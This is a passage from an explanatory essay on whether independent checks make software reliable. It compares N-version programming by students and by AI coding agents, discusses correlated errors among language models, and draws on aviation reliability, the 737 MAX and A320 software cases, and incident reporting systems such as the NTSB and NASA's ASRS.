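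Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Separating the programmers did not prevent this. The common faults examined at that stage all involved programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

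The main critic was Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming. He and his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small. They also said that their own experiments, which used stricter methods, had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The students' programs were also better than some of the critics' own, failing on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in one earlier experiment, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs used a method close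 to the critics' and also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing on the main point, that engineers cannot simply assume independence. It doesn't show how often programs written by professional teams would fail together, since all these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the assumption failed for their problem, and they accepted that several versions might still be better than one.

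### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

Programs written by people with nothing in common can still fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on an easy one. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one in 4 million inputs. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 of inputs, or one in 40,000, which is 100 times as often.

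In general, the chance that two such versions both fail is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much the chance of failure differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. For the pharmacy program, a weight in pounds is a hard input, because any programmer, human or AI, told only to expect "a weight" might assume kilograms.

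### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, running on 23 different models. They asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

The table compares the two experiments. The last row gives the result that the versions' individual failure rates would imply if they were independent.

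| | Students, 1980s | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures per million tests, one version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, majority of three | About 40 | 131 |
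| The same, if independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

Voting reduced the AI versions' failures by a factor of three. If the versions had failed independently, it would have reduced them by a factor of more than 1,000. Voting had reduced failures in the students' programs by a factor of about 18.

One mistake caused most of the failures in the AI versions. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points are almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is much larger than necessary. When two of the three voting programs had this fault, they outvoted the correct one. About 32 per cent of the possible trios of programs still failed at least once, and those trios failed about 416 times each on average.

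All 11 Codex versions that passed the entry tests also passed all million tests. Choosing Codex would therefore have been better than voting among three random versions, if someone had known in advance to choose it. The experiment covers only one problem, whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They counted a result as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Voting among three versions raised the average proportion of correct results from 88 to 90 per cent. This was 43 per cent of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all three versions came from the same model, the share was only 27 per cent. Changing the wording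 of the prompt made little difference.

No combination did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97 per cent, while the better model in that pair reached 98 per cent alone. The study used mostly small or older models, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text and code. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models reproduced known bugs more often than the corrected code, although their training data contained more of the corrections than of the bugs.

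In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes across companies.

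This also affects AI reviewers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, the grader scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

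Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is mistaken, even very different models will agree on an answer marked wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models' agreement with the amount expected from how often other models choose each wrong option on that question.

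It is also unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more mistakes, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two models' programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. The second measure is more relevant to voting and code review, but that result comes from far fewer models.

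### One model as author, tester and reviewer

A survey reported by Kerner found that many organisations have AI agents review their own code. Aircraft software standards, by contrast, require someone other than the author to do some of the checking.

If an AI assumes that all of the pharmacy's weights are in kilograms when it writes the code, it will probably assume the same when it writes the tests. A reviewer who sees only the code and the tests will find that they agree, and will see nothing to suggest that a ward might use pounds.

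Two studies found that when an AI has already seen faulty code, the tests it writes often miss the faults. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) reports that tests an AI wrote after producing faulty code detected only 14 per cent of the faults, significantly fewer than tests it generated independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models were shown faulty code and wrote tests for it. On average, only 2.98 per cent of the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version, as a useful test should. Many of the others treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

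A simple remedy is to have a separate agent write the tests from the request. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), this helps only if the second agent does not pick up the first one's misreading from its code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may misread the request in the same way.

For code review, the evidence that separation helps is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewers by F1, a score that combines the share of real faults they find with the share of their warnings that are correct. When the model that wrote the code also reviewed it, hiding the conversation that produced the code raised its score by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A strong model other than the original scored highest, but its lead over the original model with the conversation hidden was not statistically significant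 either. Smaller, cheaper models from other companies had no advantage over the original model.

The same problem can affect many companies at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask an AI for a dose program, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of containing the pounds fault. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals will have it, and almost certainly no more than 30. If every hospital uses the same model and it always makes the same choice, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will have the fault and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but if all 1,000 programs have the fault, no hospital has a correct one to compare with its own. The real risk is between these two cases, because requests differ and a model does not always write the same program.

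Downer describes a small version of this in aviation, when multiple engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 after the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and left the same oil seals out of each.

### The case for cheap and imperfect checks

Partly independent checks can still be worth having, especially when they cost little. A second team of programmers may cost as much as the first, but an AI can write another version or review a change in minutes. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. Their worst single version failed 10,469 times in a million tests, while no majority vote of three versions failed more than 419 times.

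Suppose a hospital calculates each dose with two programs written by different AI models and calls a pharmacist whenever the answers differ. Each program is wrong once in 10,000 orders. If one wrong answer in ten is the same in both programs, a wrong dose will get through once in 100,000 orders. That is at least 1,000 times as often as if the programs failed independently, but only a tenth as often as with one program. At 2,000 orders a day, the programs would disagree about once every three days, so pharmacists would have little extra work.

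This is a good argument for ordinary software, where a tenfold improvement is valuable and people can deal with the remaining failures. It is much weaker for a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours, because the shared failures alone would almost certainly exceed that limit.

Giving a check different information can make it more independent. For example, aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals. A hospital could compare each dose with the maximum for the child's age, which doesn't depend on weight. This could catch an error that two weight-based programs would both make, such as confusing pounds with kilograms. The age check still would not be fully independent, because a nurse who opened the wrong child's record would give it and the weight-based programs the wrong information.

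### What to measure before claiming a gain

A team that wants to know how much an AI reviewer adds to its tests needs to count the faults that get past both. Suppose that, of 1,000 known faults, the tests miss 100 and the reviewer, working separately, also misses 100. If the misses were independent, about ten faults would get past both, so adding the reviewer would cut the number of missed faults by 90 per cent. If 60 get past both, the reduction is only 40 per cent. The reviewer has then caught 40 of the 90 extra faults expected under independence, or 44 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues use essentially the same measure for voting.

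The known faults should resemble those in the team's real work, and the team should record how severe each one is. Planted faults may be too easy to find, because somebody has already thought of them. The number of faults also limits how low a failure rate the team can claim. Even if at least one check caught every one of 1,000 faults, the rule of three would support an upper limit of only about one in 330 on the rate at which both checks miss a fault.

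The team also has to count the working code a reviewer breaks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures whether the final program is more correct than the original draft, and counts repairs separately from changes that break working code. For example, a reviewer that repairs 40 programs and breaks 15 produces a net gain of 25 working programs.

When several versions run together, the team should measure how often a majority fails on the same input, using inputs typical of real use. At aviation's limit, this is as impractical as testing a single program because, as Butler and Finelli show, any two of three versions must also fail together less than once in a billion hours. The measurement is practical for more modest targets, but the team should repeat it whenever it replaces one of the models, because the new model may share more mistakes with the others.

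## Why years of service with a stable design matter

A team that changes its AI model has to measure again how well its checks work. Aircraft makers can reuse far more of their earlier evidence, because a new airliner is mostly an old design with improvements. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that this slow change is a large part of why airliners are so reliable, and that other industries can't match that reliability by copying aviation's tests and calculations.

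### Downer's argument

1. Regulators have to judge a new airliner before it carries passengers, so they need a prediction.
2. No test can run long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Engineers therefore test the parts and multiply the results, assuming that duplicate parts fail independently.
3. Every test and every model leaves out some of the real world, and nobody can be sure that the omissions are harmless.
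4. At ordinary levels of reliability, small omissions seldom matter. At one failure in a billion hours, a very small one can make the prediction wrong.
5. Tests and models alone should therefore not be enough to predict such a low failure rate, or to design an aircraft that achieves it.
6. Airliners achieve it anyway, and the predictions have usually been right.
7. Something besides tests and models must explain this.

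Bird-strike tests illustrate the third step. Engineers run an engine at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They don't use thawed birds, which have lost moisture. Experts still argue about the type, number and speed of the birds. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one with its left engine is more likely to hit another with its right, which undermines the multiplication in the second step.

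The sixth step is possible because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, which eventually builds a record that people can compare with the predictions. The comparison works better for whole aircraft than for single systems. The jets that Boeing counts flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that rate, they would need about 38 years to fly the 3 billion hours that would confirm a single limit of one in a billion.

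Downer's explanation has three parts. The first is design stability, a reluctance to adopt new shapes, materials or principles until others have used them for a long time. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. The second is enormous service experience. The third is continual correction, which Downer calls "recursive practice". After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

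Long service, a stable design and the correction of faults depend on one another. Rare faults appear only after many flights, and the lessons from them are often very specific, such as how metal around one pattern of rivets weakens in damp, salty air. That lesson does not help if the next aircraft has no such rivets. A stable design and a long record are enough to predict precisely how often even a bad aircraft will fail, but improving the aircraft also requires correcting its faults.

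Manufacturers have strong incentives to be patient, because a reputation for unreliability can ruin an aircraft's sales. Rules cannot fully replace those incentives. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" but can never define a light modification exactly. He wrote this after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing. Such a simple mistake suggested to him that Boeing's culture had weakened.

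### Why other technologies cannot borrow the record

If Downer is right, aviation learned how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, not complex machines in general. A manufacturer with a very different design would have to start almost from the beginning.

Concorde had unusual wings, special alloys and a higher cruising altitude than other airliners. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in July 2000. That is 20 per million flights, about eight times the final average that Airbus gives for the earliest jets. With only one crash to go on, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 110 per million. Concorde had no fatal crashes before that day, but even 50,000 flights without a crash would rule out only rates above about one in 17,000 flights.

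Downer's main target is nuclear power, whose regulators approve reactors with calculations much like aviation's. In 2011, only about 400 reactors were working, with many different designs. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about a tenth of the number needed to demonstrate the required reliability. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends these doubts to other technologies, including deep-sea drilling platforms.

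After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts argued that those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to matter elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, the accident-free years of one design are not evidence about another either. Likewise, anyone who dismisses a faulty program because an older AI model wrote it cannot count the older model's good programs as evidence that the new one is reliable.

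### Objections

Engineers build many useful things using imperfect tests. The historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and Downer agrees. Downer's argument applies only to extremely low failure rates, so it does not cover most AI-written software.

Another objection is that airliners have changed more than Downer allows. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry is, but by that reasoning any evidence of radical change would count as evidence of caution. The newest generation of jets relies most on computers and has the lowest accident rate, so stability cannot mean avoiding new technology. A more defensible claim is that manufacturers added new technology gradually, after gaining experience with it elsewhere.

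The argument also works by elimination, so it leaves open how much slow change contributed to the good record of aircraft software. Rushby lists slow change as only one of several possible reasons for that record. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a series of small improvements could produce a trustworthy machine if each stayed in service long enough to build up a convincing record. But they warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it, and they consider such surprises even more likely in software.

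### How engines earned longer ocean flights

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine stopped. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of that time. In 1985 the FAA allowed suitable aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 up to 180 minutes, under permissions known as ETOPS. The limits below apply to the average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet.

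| Longest diversion | Highest allowed shutdown rate |
|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine hours |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine hours |
| Over 180 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine hours |

Suppose each engine on a twin-engine plane shuts down once in 50,000 hours on average, independently of the other. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of them stops is about 16/50,000. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000, so both stop on about one in 52 million flights. This risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so a diversion three times as long is equally safe if the engines are only about 1.7 times as reliable.

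The service record is useful because shutdowns of one engine are common enough to count. The FAA's standard route requires 250,000 engine hours, in which engines at the maximum shutdown rate for 180-minute approval would shut down about five times. Regulators can use that rate to estimate the risk of losing both engines without waiting for it to happen. The estimate assumes that the engines fail independently, so airlines also take precautions against shared causes, such as one mechanic making the same mistake on both engines.

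The Boeing 777 is a difficult case for Downer's argument, because the FAA approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it entered service in 1995. Boeing had tested the aircraft and its engines extensively and had ten years of experience with the 767 on long ocean flights. The approval relied partly on that experience, but well-chosen tests did replace part of the usual service record.

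A software team could take a similar approach, letting an AI release more kinds of change without human review as the share of reversed changes falls. The team would have to reconsider that permission whenever it replaced the model.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967 and had a very long record by the time the MAX version entered service in 2017. The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which made its nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of their manuals.

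MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a vane near the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS did not compare them. If the vane in use read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, then push it down again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing graded an unwanted push from MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure. A major failure only has to be rarer than one in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so a design with one sensor could pass. Boeing had tested unwanted pushes in a simulator, but without the other false warnings that a faulty vane would set off. During development it had also roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed.

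On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX left Jakarta with a vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, and the pilots cut power to the motor that moves the tail. They could not move the tail by hand at that speed, so they restored power. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

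Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

The safety record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts that the MAX kept, but it was no evidence about MCAS, the MAX's new flight-control software, and only weak evidence about how pilots would react to it. Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. The crashes also show a danger in relying on stability, because a familiar design is so valuable that a manufacturer may be tempted to treat a large change as a small one.

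### The Airbus A320 recall

In November 2025, a software change in one computer grounded thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft, a type in service since 1988. The previous month, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. According to a notice from French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The drop had probably begun as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American investigators' records, the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries.

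On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the A320's flight controls need. Radiation can change a 0 to a 1 in any computer's memory, but the aircraft's latest software, L104, had made this more dangerous. EASA also attributes the aircraft's susceptibility to a software update. The update was meant to protect the aircraft against loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

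Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested as one possible explanation that the new software might act on some condition that the old software ignored. If corrupted data made that condition appear to be met, only the new software would move the elevators. The cause was still not certain in July 2026, when EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) called the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor. The directive warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

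About 6,000 of the 11,300 A320-family aircraft were potentially affected, and EASA ordered airlines to fix them before they carried passengers again. About two thirds only needed their previous software restored, while hundreds might need new hardware, according to The National (2025). The FAA estimated the work would take three hours per aircraft. Airlines finished most of the work within days, and FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

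The A320's record covers many versions of its software. Decades of flights with earlier versions could not reveal a weakness in version L104, which was present in every aircraft with an affected computer. Going back to the previous version restored a design with a longer record, but it may also have removed the protection that L104 had added.

*Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that U.S. airlines have for years refused to install the latest flight management software on the 737 MAX because of its many glitches, and still use a version from nearly a decade ago. In October 2026 the FAA reviewed one glitch, which can appear when pilots abandon a landing, and decided it was not a safety risk.

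### What counts as the same design for AI-written software

AI companies replace their models every few months, but a program does not change when the model that wrote it is retired, just as an aircraft does not change when its designer leaves. If the pharmacy's dose program has handled 3 million orders correctly, that record still applies. But the team lacks evidence about the new model, so it no longer knows how often its AI makes mistakes or how many of them its tests will catch.

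| What changes | What part of the record survives | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model, but not the program | The program's entire service record | The new model's mistakes, and how well existing checks catch them |
| A few lines of the program | The record of any part the edit cannot affect | The edited part and everything that depends on it |
| All of the code, for the same job | The requirements, tests, logs of real inputs and list of past failures | The failure rate of the new code |
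| The job, so that the AI writes a new program | The record of reused parts in similar conditions, and a rough rate of bad changes if the model and checks are the same | The new program as a whole |
| The users or their data | The record on inputs of the same kind | Anything the program has not met before |

New programs are hard to judge because nobody can measure how similar they are to old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask how closely, if at all, software that lands an aircraft automatically resembles software that controls it throughout the flight. A team can reduce the problem by having its AI build new programs largely from old, widely used parts.

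A small edit can make a program much less reliable than its long record suggests. After 3 million correct doses, the pharmacy program's failure rate is probably below one in a million. If an edit has a 1 per cent chance of adding a fault that causes one wrong dose in 1,000, it adds, on average, one wrong dose in 100,000, ten times the old limit.

Replacing the model also makes it harder to learn from failures. When engineers correct a weak part after a crash, later aircraft get the better part, but correcting a fault in one program doesn't change the AI that wrote it, so the AI may repeat the fault in the next program. If the fault takes a year to appear, the team may already have replaced that model two or three times. The lesson will last only if somebody records it in a form that the next model has to follow, such as a test or shared code.

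### Whether faster use and faster fixes make up for this

People often reply that software does not need decades of service, because a popular program may get more use in a day than an airliner gets in years, and its makers can correct a fault within hours.

This is a good reply for faults that show up often and that somebody notices. In the example of the edited dose program, 3,000 correct doses after the edit would cut the chance that the edit had added the fault from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The average extra risk would fall to one wrong dose in 2 million. A hospital with 2,000 orders a day would reach 3,000 doses in a day and a half, while a service with 10 million uses a day would take less than half a minute.

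Frequent releases remove much of this advantage. If the larger service releases ten versions a day, each version gets about a million uses, which at best supports a failure-rate limit of one in 330,000. With one release a month, each version would get 300 million uses, enough to support a limit of one in 100 million.

Some conditions occur only at certain times, however many people use a program. Ten million people who use it on the same day in March do not test it on 29 February, at the end of the tax year or during a solar storm. L104 was on thousands of aircraft by the time its weakness was discovered.

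Fast fixes also depend on someone noticing the failure and on its harm being tolerable. A photo app's developers can learn from a million small failures, but a hospital should not plan to learn from wrong doses, and it cannot correct one that nobody notices.

The reply is therefore strong for a busy online service whose failures are obvious and do little harm, but weak for the pharmacy program. If that program handled 730,000 orders in a year without being changed, and pharmacists checked them all and found no wrong dose, the record would support a limit of one wrong dose in about 240,000 orders. For a program that changes every week, the limit would be one in 4,700.

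## How failures are reported and investigated

People can correct a failure only if somebody notices and reports it. In American aviation, the aircraft's operator, usually an airline, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2026) sets out what counts. An accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Airlines must also report certain incidents that fall short of this, such as a fire in flight or a malfunction of the flight controls, even if everybody walks away unharmed.

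### From one aircraft to a worldwide order

The sudden drop of JetBlue Flight 1230 in October 2025 was one of these incidents because a flight-control malfunction is on the list. It was not an accident under the American definition, since all 22 injuries were minor. According to NTSB Reports, the NTSB learned of it the same day and opened an investigation the next day. The rules required JetBlue to keep its recordings, maintenance records and internal memos about the event until investigators released them.

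JetBlue had meanwhile repaired the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) quotes the defect report that JetBlue sent to the FAA. The airline attributed the problem to one of the computers that control the elevators, and said mechanics had replaced it, tested the system and found no further faults. If the investigation had ended there, thousands of other aircraft would have kept the same weakness. A software team likewise stops too early if it restarts a crashed server without investigating why it crashed.

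Investigators sent the flight recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington and the suspect computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France, where NTSB staff watched the examination. The FAA, JetBlue and the pilots' union took part, and Airbus, Thales and EASA advised the French investigators. So although the NTSB led the investigation, the companies that knew most about the system supplied much of the expertise. Airbus, for example, identified the software's design as a possible factor.

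On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus warned airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued binding orders. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the American order covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work, at a labour cost of $255 each. An unrepaired aircraft could make at most three more flights, without passengers, to reach a repair base. The FAA skipped its usual public consultation because it considered the danger too urgent to allow time for one.

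The regulators could act before anyone had established the cause, because such an order requires only a good reason to think that other aircraft have the same unsafe condition. In July 2026, after a public consultation, EASA replaced its emergency order with one that defined the affected computers more clearly and allowed more kinds of replacement. NTSB Reports still lists the investigation as ongoing.

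### Why investigators don't regulate or assign blame

The NTSB can recommend a change, but the power to order one belongs to the FAA. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the NTSB concluded that the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing had contributed. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists 19 new recommendations. In one, the NTSB asks the FAA to order airlines to fit an improved panel design to every affected aircraft once the FAA has certified the design. If the FAA had investigated itself, it would have found this conclusion about its oversight harder to reach, and the public would have had less reason to believe a finding that cleared it.

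Federal rules, according to a copy published by CustomsMobile, also describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no opposing parties and are not meant to determine blame or liability. The reasoning is that an engineer who expects punishment for a mistake has a strong motive to hide it.

Investigators leave blame to the courts. Passengers from Flight 1230 have sued Airbus, Thales and JetBlue, alleging among other things that the manufacturers tested the software too little. The NTSB's investigation was still open at the time, according to Aviation A2Z's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus After A320 Suddenly Loses Altitude* (2026). American law bars the board's conclusions about an accident's cause from lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts investigators collect.

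### When nobody acts on a warning

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that investigators found records of thousands of earlier cases in which helicopters and commercial aircraft had come unsafely close near the airport.

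After a near miss near Reagan National Airport (DCA) in 2013, a working group recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route. The FAA did neither. It closed part of the route only after the mid-air collision, when the NTSB made an urgent recommendation, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

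Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that the board had made recommendations for decades to prevent such collisions, and that they had been "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored." According to FedScoop, she also complained that investigators were denied access to some FAA reports and that many people were afraid to talk to them. An investigation that is independent and promises not to assign blame can still fail to get the information it needs.

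The NTSB finished this investigation in a year, which is quick for a complex accident, and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, Homendy (2026) was still pressing for action on them in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. A year-long investigation of AI-written code could still help the people running the program, but its advice about the model might arrive when the model was no longer in use.

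### NASA's confidential reports

Most dangerous mistakes in aviation end without an accident, and often only the people involved know about them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

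The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Pilots and others distrusted the promise because the FAA could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It began on 15 April 1976.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by sending NASA a report within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must also have been accidental, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not reveal that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Even when the pilot avoids the penalty, the FAA can still record the new violation.

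Two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the sender with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original.

If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. In one case, pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, where aircraft circle while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the error and arranged a correction. Each group could have followed its own chart correctly and still caused a conflict, much as an error can arise when a ward records weights in pounds and a program is designed for kilograms.

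NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It also takes some credit for larger changes, including the rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. But it cannot order anyone to fix anything. There is strong evidence that the system finds hazards, but its effect on the accident rate has not been measured, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

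### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose pharmacists at one hospital make 40 dangerous errors in a year and report half of them, while pharmacists at another make 100 and report one in ten. The first hospital has 20 reports and the second has 10, so the second looks twice as safe even though its pharmacists made more errors.

The number of safety reports NASA receives is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reports rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, perhaps because of more flying, more mistakes or more willingness to report them. They fell 39 per cent to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall is little evidence that each flight became safer.

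The FAA warns that people differ in how much they know about the system and in how serious they think an incident must be to be worth reporting. It therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends in general. NASA also does not check whether the reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

The counts can still establish a minimum number of incidents. People reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, according to a statement from the system quoted in doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Even if some of these reports were mistaken, there are enough to show a problem worth fixing.

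A survey of randomly chosen pilots could in principle produce a rate, because researchers would know how many pilots they had asked and how much those pilots had flown, but faulty memories make the answers less reliable. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed one such survey, in which pilots reported 928 landings while another aircraft was on the same runway. One pilot reported 100 of these, and 14 pilots reported 10 each. Such round numbers suggest that many pilots were guessing.

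### What software has instead

Companies often publish their own accounts of major software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company published a technical explanation within three weeks. Such reports can be quick and detailed, but the company normally decides which failures to explain, what to leave out and whether its management contributed.

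The United States briefly had something closer to an NTSB for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Created in 2022, it brought together officials and private experts to study major breaches. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* calls it an advisory body, so it could not order repairs. It also could not compel companies to give evidence.

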